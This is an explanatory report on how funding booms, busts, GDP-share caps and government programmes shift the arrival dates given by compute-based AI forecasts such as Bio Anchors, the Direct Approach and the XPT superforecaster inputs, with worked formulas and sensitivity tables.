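# Spending booms, busts and state funding in compute-based forecasts of advanced AI

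## How these models turn spending into an arrival date

Compute-based forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability, such as doing most of the work that people now do. "Compute" means computation and the hardware that performs it. An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when computers adjust its internal numbers to fit a large body of data, and for more than a decade models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much compute it would take to train a system with the chosen level of ability, then work out when a developer could first afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report is the best-known early forecast of this kind, and several groups have since built successors.

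Spending enters the models at the second step. A forecast that projects today's growth in AI budgets could be wrong about the arrival date if there is a boom, a collapse in funding or a large government programme. The size of the error depends on simple arithmetic that nearly all the models share.

### The growth identity

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). How much a developer can use in one training run depends on its spending and on price-performance, the number of operations each dollar buys. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Some authors call it software progress because better training data accounts for part of it.

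To put all of this on one scale, forecasters use effective compute, which Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for a research group that tracks trends in AI. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. A developer that spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a run, with methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year, has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. So:

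$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{price-performance} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten and growth of 0.5 OOM a year means multiplying by about 3.2 each year. In those units the growth rates add:

$$g = g_{\text{spending}} + g_{\text{price-performance}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

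The compute requirement is the effective compute that a forecaster assumes the milestone needs. If *G* is the gap in OOM between that requirement and the largest training run today, the years to arrival are

$$T = \frac{G}{g}$$

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett reduced the problem to the same quantities: the compute required for training, and the growth rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. He added that spending plausibly tops out at some significant fraction of world output.

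For example, suppose the gap is 5 orders of magnitude (OOM), and each year spending grows by 0.4 OOM, price-performance by 0.15 and algorithmic efficiency by 0.5. Together these close 1.05 OOM of the gap a year, so the milestone arrives in about 4.8 years.

Models differ in how they set spending and in which milestone they forecast. Some treat investment as exogenous, meaning that the forecaster assumes a spending path. Others treat it as endogenous, meaning that the model calculates the path from its own equations, for instance from the profits that AI earns. One possible milestone is based on time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses to measure progress. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A forecast that uses this measure needs a further step to convert compute into time horizon.

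### What a shock to spending costs

Suppose a funding crisis cuts the money for a training run to a tenth, after which spending grows at its old rate. This is a level shock. The developer has lost 1 OOM and regains it at the total rate of 1.05 OOM a year, so the date slips by a little under a year. A one-time cut of *x* OOM costs

$$\text{delay} = \frac{x}{g}$$

and a one-time jump of the same size brings the date forward by as much. The total rate belongs in the denominator because cheaper chips and better algorithms go on closing the gap while budgets recover. Halving a budget removes only 0.3 OOM, which costs about three and a half months. The remaining gap does not appear in the formula at all.

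A level shock to spending shifts the date in the same way as an error in the compute requirement, and those errors can be very large. In 2023, Barnett centred his own estimate of the compute requirement for transformative AI (roughly, AI that sets off explosive economic growth) near 10³² FLOP with that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. An error of one standard deviation moves the date in the example by 2.9 years, as much as a thousandfold jump or fall in spending would.

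A growth shock is a lasting change in how fast spending grows. If growth falls by *δ* OOM a year,

$$\text{delay} = \frac{G}{g-\delta} - \frac{G}{g} = \frac{G\,\delta}{g\,(g-\delta)}$$

Here the size of the gap does matter. Halving spending growth, from 0.4 to 0.2 OOM a year, adds 1.1 years in the example. It would add 0.4 years with only 2 OOM to go, and 2.2 years with 10 OOM to go. Halving algorithmic progress adds 1.5 years, and halving the growth of price-performance adds 0.4. Ending spending growth altogether adds 2.9 years, more than twice the delay from halving it, because the same reduction in the total rate adds more delay when that rate is already lower. Even without spending growth, the developer still pays the same sum for each year's largest run and gets more for it every year.

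In a temporary pause, spending stands still for *d* years and then grows at its old rate from where it stopped. The developer has forgone *d* years of spending growth, so the pause works like a level shock of that size:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{d \times g_{\text{spending}}}{g}$$

In the example, a two-year pause delays the milestone by about nine months. If spending returns to its original path before the milestone, the formula gives no delay. This probably understates the delay, since restoring spending does not replace the research missed during the pause.

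Forecasters also limit the spending itself. Willingness to spend is the most that they assume a developer will pay for one training run in a given year, and some models place a GDP-share cap on it, a ceiling set as a percentage of national or world output. Once spending hits the ceiling it can grow only as fast as the economy, and 3% a year is barely 0.01 OOM. Take that as zero and let *h* be the headroom, in OOM, between spending today and the cap. A cap that binds before the milestone gives

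$$T = \frac{G-h}{g_{\text{price-performance}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}}$$

With 1 OOM of headroom, spending in the example reaches the cap after two and a half years, and the milestone arrives after 6.2 years instead of 4.8. Doubling the cap brings the milestone forward by about half a year. With more than 1.9 OOM of headroom, the milestone arrives before spending reaches the cap, so raising the cap further doesn't change the date.

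All four formulas treat compute as if developers bought it afresh each year, but chips last longer than that. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You points out that the stock of compute can keep growing for years even when capital spending is flat. An investment slump therefore affects the largest training runs later and less severely than the formulas imply, at least for a developer that keeps its chips.

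### Growth rates in late 2026

The example's rates are close to estimates published in 2024. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, or 0.38 OOM a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also from 2024, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a fall of 0.45 OOM a year.

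Newer figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing 5× a year (0.7 OOM) on average since 2020. This figure already includes both spending and chip performance per dollar, so adding a separate hardware term would count hardware improvements twice. On the same dashboard, training costs rise 3.5× a year (0.54 OOM) and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49× (0.17 OOM), which together give 0.71 OOM, consistent with the overall figure.

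The same sum works for the industry as a whole, where growth is slower. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, or 0.40 OOM. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies that buy most of the chips, grows about 70% a year, or 0.23 OOM. Adding 0.17 OOM for price-performance gives the same 0.40.

"Spending growth" can mean 0.54 OOM a year for a single training run or 0.23 for the whole industry's data centres. Leading developers can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but that share cannot exceed 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, compute spending is rising 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. In You's rough illustration, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, so they hold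 about 80% within five years.

Developers have also been training for longer, which raises the cost of a run without requiring more chips. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, that runs beyond roughly nine months make poor economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute growth in the example would be 0.15 OOM a year slower, and the arrival date would be 0.8 years later. Developers could respond by using more chips per run.

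Growth has also been less steady than these averages suggest. Chip sales grew about 6× in 2023, before growth slowed to the present 2.5×. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 5× trend in training compute is based on sparse data after early 2025, because the leading companies disclose little.

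Algorithmic progress is by far the least certain term. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, or 1 OOM, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he says his number might change from one day to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range, 2–6×, taken from a 2024 study. Most estimates come from comparing published models, with few data points and patchy information about post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model.

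With the newer rates and the same gap of 5 OOM, the milestone in the example arrives in 2.9 years on Ho's best guess, 5 years at the bottom of his interval and 2.1 years at the top. Halving the growth of training spending adds about seven months on the best guess and 1.9 years at the bottom of the interval. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore has a larger effect than quite a severe slowdown in spending, as long as the two are independent.

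### When algorithmic progress depends on compute

The models differ mainly on whether algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth. Suppose instead that it rises and falls in proportion to compute growth. In the original example, compute grows by 0.55 OOM a year (spending plus price-performance) and algorithms improve by 0.5, so each OOM of compute brings 0.91 OOM of algorithmic progress. If spending growth halves, compute grows by 0.35 OOM a year and algorithms improve by only 0.32. The milestone then takes 7.5 years, a delay of 2.7 years, compared with 1.1 years if algorithmic progress is independent.

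| Change in the illustrative example | Delay if algorithms improve independently (years) | Delay if algorithmic progress follows compute (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending growth halves | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Spending growth ends | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Two-year pause in spending growth | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| One-time tenfold cut in spending | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Price-performance growth halves | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Algorithmic progress halves for other reasons | 1.5 | 1.5 |
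| Compute requirement is ten times higher | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The coupled figure for the tenfold cut assumes that algorithms do not improve until compute returns to its old level. Strict proportionality is an extreme case. If only half of algorithmic progress follows compute, halving spending growth delays arrival by 1.8 years.

There are two reasons to expect algorithmic progress to depend partly on compute. First, researchers need experiment compute to test ideas, in addition to the compute for the final training run. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so a laboratory short of chips takes longer to find out which ideas to keep. METR derives a link between compute and algorithmic progress in its model of a compute slowdown. Second, some methods improve results only at large scale. Barnett thought both reasons could explain why algorithms had contributed about as much as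 hardware to progress in chess engines and several kinds of mathematical solver, but he recommended holding this conclusion only tentatively.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues provided better evidence for the effect of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared how performance improved with compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage of modern methods exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. On this account, much of what earlier researchers recorded as a steady flow of inventions was these two changes becoming more valuable as training compute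 grew. A follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimates progress at only about 1.6× a year, or 0.2 OOM, with data and model size held fixed.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the headline figure is an extrapolation five orders of magnitude beyond their data. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training experimentally. Ho suspects that better data explains a large part of recent progress. He notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits poorly with strict coupling. Data work may need less compute than architectural research, but nobody has measured how much less.

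If software progress didn't depend on compute growth at all, a software-only intelligence explosion would also be possible, in which AI systems research how to improve their successors and progress keeps accelerating with no growth in hardware. Ho considers compute a serious bottleneck and thinks such an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the evidence. Even so, he gives a roughly 15% chance of five OOM of software progress within a year once AI research is automated. That would close the whole gap in the example with no increase in spending.

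## Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach: spending that grows until it reaches a share of GDP

Ajeya Cotra wrote Bio Anchors in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how soon to prepare for transformative AI. She defined this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five. The report put the median arrival at around 2050. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in 2023, kept the same structure but estimated the compute requirement differently, and its current version has a median of 2029.

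Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach both take spending as an input. It starts from a chosen sum, grows at a chosen rate and levels off near a fixed share of GDP. Neither model includes a funding crisis or a government programme, so studying either event means changing those numbers by hand.

### Cotra's spending path

Cotra's path begins in 2025, with $1 billion (in 2020 dollars) spent on compute for the most expensive training run. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. From there it grows with that economy, at 3% a year.

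The $1 billion comes from extending the trend of the late 2010s. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of how compute enters such forecasts, the most expensive run in a published paper at the time was for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, at roughly $1 million. Cotra expected costs to keep doubling every few months for another five years. Reaching $1 billion in that time requires a doubling every six months. The sum looked extravagant, and *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that OpenAI's founders had started the company with $1 billion.

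Cotra expected this rapid scale-up to end around 2025, so she then switched to the slower two-year doubling, which is still growth of 41% a year. Without a ceiling, one training run would cost about $180 billion by 2040.

Cotra based her ceiling on government megaprojects. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives figures of around 0.5% of American GDP for about four years for both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, though Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts their peaks at 0.4% and 0.8%. Cotra went up to 1% because she thought advanced AI would be worth more, both economically and strategically. The comparison is loose because the Manhattan Project's budget paid for factories, laboratories and staff, whereas Cotra's 1% pays only for the computing in a single training run. A developer that spent that much on one run would need a good deal more for experiments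 and salaries, so her ceiling implies more total spending than the comparison suggests.

In 2018, Ryan Carey had already applied the 1% ceiling to the very fast growth in training compute that OpenAI was then reporting, and concluded that the trend could last only another 3.5 to 10 years.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, Cotra and Daniel Filan discussed whether anyone would pay such sums. Filan objected that willingness to spend must depend on what the money will buy. Cotra replied that her figures assume people believe they have a good chance, though not a certainty, of getting an extraordinary system. That assumption would not hold in a slump that begins when investors stop believing in AI. Critics had told her both that the ceiling was far too high and that it was far below what would be rational to pay for transformative AI.

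### When the ceiling binds

American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. Growing at 3% a year, it makes the 1% ceiling worth $243 billion in 2025. If *t* is the number of years after 2025, spending meets the ceiling when

$$1 \times 2^{t/2} = 243 \times 1.03^{t}$$

with both sides in billions of dollars. The solution is 17.3 years, so the ceiling binds in 2042, when a training run costs about $400 billion. A ceiling of 0.1% would bind in 2035, at $33 billion. One of 3% would bind in about 2046, at $1.3 trillion. A thirtyfold difference in the ceiling therefore changes the date at which it binds by only 11 years.

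Cotra gave Filan later dates. Reading from her spreadsheet, she said that spending reaches the ceiling around 2050, but she was using a doubling time of two and a half years, where Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Bio Anchors gives two. The longer doubling time explains most of the difference, since the formula above then gives 2047. The rest probably comes from the shape of the curve. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors as logistic curves, which level off gradually as they approach their limits. Cotra's other readings fit this explanation. She read around 2035 for a doubling time of one year, where the formula gives 2033, and 2070 for a doubling time of three years, where it gives 2052.

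### Which compute requirements the ceiling affects

Whether spending reaches its ceiling before the milestone depends on how much compute the milestone requires. Cotra was extremely unsure about this, and her estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude. They come from six "anchors", each a different way of comparing the training of an AI with the making of a human mind.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the evolution anchor on all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors start from a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in the horizon, Cotra's term for how long the model must act before it learns whether it has succeeded. The genome anchor is based on a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

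The table below shows how spending affects each anchor, using the central requirement and weight that Epoch AI lists for each. It assumes that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra did, and that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, the middle of her range. At her starting value of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion in 2025 buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last five columns give the change in the arrival date, in years.

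| Anchor and weight | Requirement (FLOP) | Arrival on Cotra's path | Ceiling of 0.1% | Ceiling of 3% | Spending doubles every year | Spending doubles every four years | Tenfold cut in 2025, then old growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 5% | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| Short horizon, 15% | 10³² | 2039 | +2.0 | 0 | −1.9 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| Genome, 10% | 10³³ | 2041 | +3.4 | 0 | −0.5 | +3.9 | +2.6 |
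| Medium horizon, 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2047 | +3.9 | −1.5 | 0 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| Long horizon, 20% | 10³⁷ | 2057 | +3.9 | −1.9 | 0 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Evolution, 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2072 | +3.9 | −1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is much simpler than Cotra's model, which uses a wide probability distribution around each requirement. The table also leaves out her limits on hardware and algorithmic progress, which would delay the dates for the highest requirements. She gave the remaining 10% of her weight to the possibility that every anchor is too low.

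On Cotra's path, a developer can afford about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, counted with 2025 algorithms, by the time spending reaches its ceiling. Raising the ceiling doesn't bring the date forward for a requirement below that. But anchors with 60% of the weight have central requirements above it, so the ceiling mattered a good deal to her forecast. Once spending has stopped outgrowing the economy, hardware, algorithms and GDP growth together close the gap between affordable and required compute by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, so a ceiling ten times higher or lower moves the date by at most 3.9 years. Filan made a similar point in the interview, that spending at 1% of GDP can grow by at most two more orders of magnitude.

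The early growth rate has almost the opposite pattern of effects. If spending doubles every year, the lower requirements are met up to two years sooner, but the medium-horizon date does not change, because spending is at the ceiling by 2047 either way. A boom that only moves spending earlier cannot help meet a requirement well beyond the ceiling, at least if algorithms improve independently of compute. Slower growth affects more of the anchors. If spending doubles every four years, it does not reach the ceiling until the 2060s, so every requirement except the evolution anchor's takes longer to meet.

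The same reasoning applies to a one-off crisis. A tenfold cut in 2025 delays the milestone by 2.6 years if the milestone comes before spending reaches the ceiling, but causes no delay if the compute requirement is so high that spending recovers to the ceiling first.

Cotra found the same in sensitivity tests that used her full distributions. Raising the starting sum from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Shortening the doubling time from two and a half years to one increased the probability by 2036 from 20% to 25%, a change she called "not that huge". Raising the ceiling to 10% of GDP mostly affected the middle and later years, because spending would not reach even the lower ceiling in the next 15 years.

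### Why a share of GDP?

The ceiling assumes that the size of a national economy limits what a developer can pay. An early reader of the report doubted this, arguing that multinational companies would probably do the spending and that their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. A ceiling based on world output would allow two or three more doublings of spending, which would take four to six years at Cotra's growth rate.

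Cotra considered using world output instead of national GDP. Whenever she did, she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected the whole world to remain less coordinated than something the size of a nation. The lower percentage would partly offset the larger output. She chose national GDP because it offered more historical comparisons, but said she felt quite unsure about the choice.

The dispute matters less than those four to six years suggest, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving during that time anyway. Two or three extra doublings add 0.6 to 0.9 OOM. At the rates in the table, that brings the arrival date forward by 2.4 to 3.6 years for the highest requirements and doesn't change it for the lowest.

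A limit based on company finances would be a more serious change, and Cotra thought there was a lot of room for this. A forecaster could estimate how much value a transformative model would create for the world and how much of that the developer could keep as profit, then work out what a rational firm would pay. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said the forecaster could also consider what lenders would approve and how much doubt a firm would still have before committing a trillion dollars, since people are quite risk-averse with such sums.

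The reader replied that the money might not come from a rational investment budget. Microsoft had made one of its owners rich, and he had put much of that fortune into global development, which did nothing for Microsoft's profits. A wealthy founder could likewise fund AI without seeking a profit. Cotra agreed that spending could be irrational but thought it was more likely to fall below the rational level than to exceed it, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, while firms can raise only so much capital. Her argument makes access to finance the real constraint. A percentage of GDP is at best a rough proxy for that access, and it stays fixed when credit becomes scarce.

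### What Cotra changed in 2022

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Spending played only a modest part in the change. She gave seven reasons for expecting AI sooner, roughly in order of importance, and the top three all concerned the compute requirement. For example, she had come to think that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could help build everything else.

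Cotra's fourth reason was that investment and research progress are endogenous. The original report had simply extended past trends, but she now thought that if AI products made money early, investors would put more into hardware and software research than those trends implied, and progress would speed up. This reason concerned research funding more than the budget for a training run.

She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which should have been nearly ten times higher. The correction has the same effect as a tenfold jump in spending, except that a ceiling on spending doesn't cancel it. At the rates in the table, it moves the forecast earlier by 2.6 years for the lower requirements and 3.9 years for the higher ones.

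Cotra's new probabilities assumed a spending boom. She gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the probability rises by almost 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Several readers found such a sharp drop odd. Cotra explained that budgets were rising quickly because they had started low, so each year of the boom brought a large increase in compute and a good chance of success. If the boom ended without transformative AI, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing it. One reader agreed that growth must slow at some point but objected that her forecast depended on it slowing right around 2040. If nobody knows when the boom will end, the probability should level off more gradually. This objection seems right, and it applies to every forecast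 that gives spending growth a fixed end date.

### The Direct Approach's soft ceiling

The Direct Approach gets its compute requirement from scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's prediction errors to its size and the amount of data it was trained on. Epoch AI used them to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose scientific papers an expert could not reliably tell from a person's. Imitating human work this closely may be an inefficient way to automate it, so Epoch treated the result as an upper bound and shifted its estimates downward.

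Epoch AI starts with spending of $61 million on the largest training run of 2023, a figure based on a tentative guess at the cost of GPT-4. Spending is limited to a share of world output, which Epoch AI puts at $117 trillion in 2023. Epoch AI was unsure what the share should be, so each simulation draws a different one. The median share is 0.14%, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. For 2023, that interval is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The median is $165 billion, somewhat less than Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP.

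A smooth function then keeps spending below the limit:

$$\kappa(v, l) = l\left(1 - e^{-v/l}\right)$$

Here *v* is what spending would be with no limit, and *l* is the limit. When *v* is a tenth of *l*, the function returns 95% of *v*, so the limit hardly matters. When *v* equals *l*, spending is 63% of the limit, and it reaches 95% of the limit only when *v* is three times *l*. Spending growth therefore starts to slow well before spending nears the limit.

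For example, take 2030, with the median share and spending growth of 196% a year, the middle of the range in Epoch AI's text. Unlimited spending would be $61 million × 2.96⁷, or about $121 billion. With world output growing at 2.6% a year, the limit has risen to $197 billion. So:

$$197 \times \left(1 - e^{-121/197}\right) \approx 91$$

The largest training run of 2030 costs $91 billion, three quarters of what it would have cost without a limit. In 2031 it costs about $168 billion, an increase of 85% where the unlimited path again rises by 196%. In 2032 the increase is 23%, and after that spending grows only as fast as the world economy. (The published equations add a one-year lag, which this example omits.)

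Spending grows so fast in this version that the hundredfold uncertainty about its limit matters less than its size suggests. Without a limit, spending would reach the low end of the interval in 2028 and the high end in late 2032 or 2033. The model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, so in more than half of its simulations transformative AI arrives before a median limit has fully taken hold. The limit mainly affects the slow later decades, and the probability rises by only 6 percentage points between 2050 and 2100. Epoch AI warned that models that extend trends this way can overstate the chance of especially long timelines, and said the results were not its researchers' overall view.

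### The October 2023 revision

The growth rate of 196% a year comes from an update to the original release. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its 80% interval for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, or from roughly 0.13–0.28 OOM a year to 0.39–0.54. The researchers had previously used the trend for only the very largest training runs, but now thought it sounder to use the trend for all the significant runs in their data. This was a bold change for a forecast about the largest run, because the bottom of the new interval is close to the top of the historical range they cite for large-scale runs between 2015 and 2022, which is 26% to 151% a year.

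The technical appendix still describes the older version. It draws spending growth from a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 points, which gives an 80% interval of 34% to 91%, the same range Epoch AI says it replaced. Its base rate for algorithmic progress seems even older, since it matches an interval from an internal poll that Epoch AI dropped in July 2023. In a model rebuilt from the appendix, with spending growing 62.7% a year, the largest training run of 2030 costs $1.8 billion instead of $91 billion, and uncapped spending reaches the median limit in 2040, ten years later than in the revised version.

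The model's median for transformative AI has also moved from 2036 to 2029, and its probability of transformative AI by 2050 has risen from 70% to 85%. The earlier figures come from *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares the model with forecasters' predictions. The seven-year shift cannot all be attributed to spending. In October 2023 Epoch AI also revised the model's assumptions about algorithmic progress, and that summer it had adjusted the compute requirement and fixed a bug that made the requirement far too low in a few simulations. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI must arrive this century, which on its own would make the median later.

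If price-performance and algorithms together contribute 0.65 OOM a year, as in the example at the start, the spending revision from 63% to 196% annual growth brings the milestone forward by 1.3 years for a gap of 5 OOM and by 2.7 years for a gap of 10. These figures ignore the limit on spending, and including it would reduce the gain for the larger gap. More than half of the seven-year shift therefore probably came from the other revisions.

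### The two paths against the record

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so the known costs are estimates. The last row of the table extends the $61 million estimate for 2023 at two growth rates, the 2.4× a year that Cottier and colleagues found and the 3.5× a year on Epoch AI's dashboard. The figures are in billions of dollars and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Cost of the largest training run | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | 2030, if growth continues |
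|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Direct Approach, revised growth | 0.06 | 0.53 | 1.6 | 91 |
| Direct Approach, original growth | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| Estimated trend, 2.4× to 3.5× a year | 0.06 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.84–2.6 | 28–390 |

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was a little high, but remarkably good given that the largest published run had cost about $1 million when she made it. The original Direct Approach came three years later and started from much better information, but its forecast was already several times too low by 2026. The revised version is close to the middle of the estimates.

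Bio Anchors does worse after 2025. Cotra expected spending growth to slow to about 1.4× a year just as her forecast period began, but the estimates so far show little sign of that. She projected that a training run would cost $5.7 billion by 2030, while Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of that year will require investments of hundreds of billions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a developer can use the same data centre for many runs, so one run costs less than building it. But that difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

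Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, which draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, judges that Cotra came pretty close on willingness to spend and hardware prices but made her big error on algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by 200%, according to figures Crox took from Epoch AI. The retrospective puts total growth in effective compute at 10.7× a year, against the 3.6× it attributes to both Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor model in 2023. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition systems, and had warned readers that she spent less time on it than on any other component.

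Errors in forecasting algorithmic progress move the anchors' dates more than errors in forecasting spending. Cotra's path reaches the short-horizon requirement of 10³² FLOP in 2039. That date moves to 2037 if spending doubles every year instead of every two, and to 2032 if algorithms improve by 200% a year and spending follows her original path. For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, faster spending growth doesn't change the date, but faster algorithmic progress moves it from 2047 to about 2036.

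Rapid growth also means that spending reaches the ceiling sooner. If the estimated trends continue, a single training run will cost 1% of American GDP between about 2030 and 2033, rather than in 2042. However, a tenfold change in the ceiling shifts the forecast by less than it did in Cotra's model, because algorithms now improve faster after spending has levelled off. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, a ceiling ten times lower would add a delay of about ten months on Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, and 2.1 years at the bottom of his range. At Cotra's rates, the delay was almost four years.

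## Superforecasters' spending forecasts put into two models

Changing an input to Bio Anchors or the Direct Approach is informative only if the size of the change is realistic. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, supplied alternative values from people who had not helped build either model. Its 169 participants forecast catastrophic risks, as well as the cost of the largest training run, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. Eighty were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. The rest were experts on AI, on other threats such as pandemics and nuclear war, or on catastrophic risks in general.

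The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, worked with Rose Hadshar to put these forecasts into both models. With the superforecasters' numbers, the median arrival date of transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090 in Bio Anchors and from 2036 to 2065 in the Direct Approach. In both models, spending growth accounts for more of the shift than any other input. No other published exercise compares the effect of spending with that of other inputs so directly, but its ranking of the inputs needs careful interpretation.

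### The rival inputs

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions relevant to Bio Anchors. They forecast values for particular years, and Hadshar inferred growth rates from those values. For example, the median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that this cost doubles every 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest run of 2050 would cost about $300 million.

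The figures in brackets are growth rates in OOM a year. Epoch AI's column shows the inputs it used in mid-2023, before it raised them.

| Input | Cotra | Epoch AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2.5 years (0.12) | Grows 34–91% a year (0.13–0.28) | Doubles every 8.4 years (0.04) |
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years (0.12) | Not part of the comparison | Doubles every 4.1 years (0.07) |
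| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years (0.09–0.15) | 0.21–0.65 | Requirement halves every 1.6 years (0.19) |
| Starting cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $60 million in 2023 | $35 million in 2024 |

Cotra and the forecasters reached their spending figures by opposite routes. Cotra started from what a company could raise. The largest technology firms held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, their market values were about ten times that, and she thought a firm could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project of this kind. She concluded that a developer could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project by 2040, of which about $100 billion would pay for the final training run. Getting there from $1 billion in 2025 takes a doubling roughly every two years. (The 2.5 years in the table is the slower figure that she also used.)

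Most of the forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. In the written rationales that Hadshar quotes, they noted that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Some expected a shortage of text to keep models small. Others suspected that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon stop paying for it. Those who forecast higher spending cited competition between rich companies, profits from AI, or a public project like the Manhattan Project, the probability of which one team called "not small".

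### Forty years of delay in Bio Anchors

As Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's inputs give a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2050, while the superforecasters' median inputs give 20%. Using the most favourable end of the superforecasters' 90% range for every input raises their figure to 32% and puts the median date at about 2065. Using the unfavourable end puts the median date after 2100.

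According to Hadshar, the doubling time of spending contributes most to the difference, and the halving time of computing prices is the other large contributor. The simplified version of Bio Anchors from the previous section shows roughly how much each input contributes. The table below uses the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, and adds the full model's limit on the total gain from algorithms. That limit is 3 OOM for this anchor and between 2 and 5 OOM for the others. With this limit, Cotra's inputs give an arrival date of 2047 and the forecasters' give 2081, reasonably close to the medians from the full model.

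| Input | Delay when only this input changes to the forecasters' value (years) | Time saved when only this input changes back to Cotra's value (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending growth | 9.4 | 24.3 |
| Growth of price-performance | 7.1 | 16.8 |
| Starting cost of the largest run | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Starting price-performance | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| Algorithmic progress | −1.6 | 0 |

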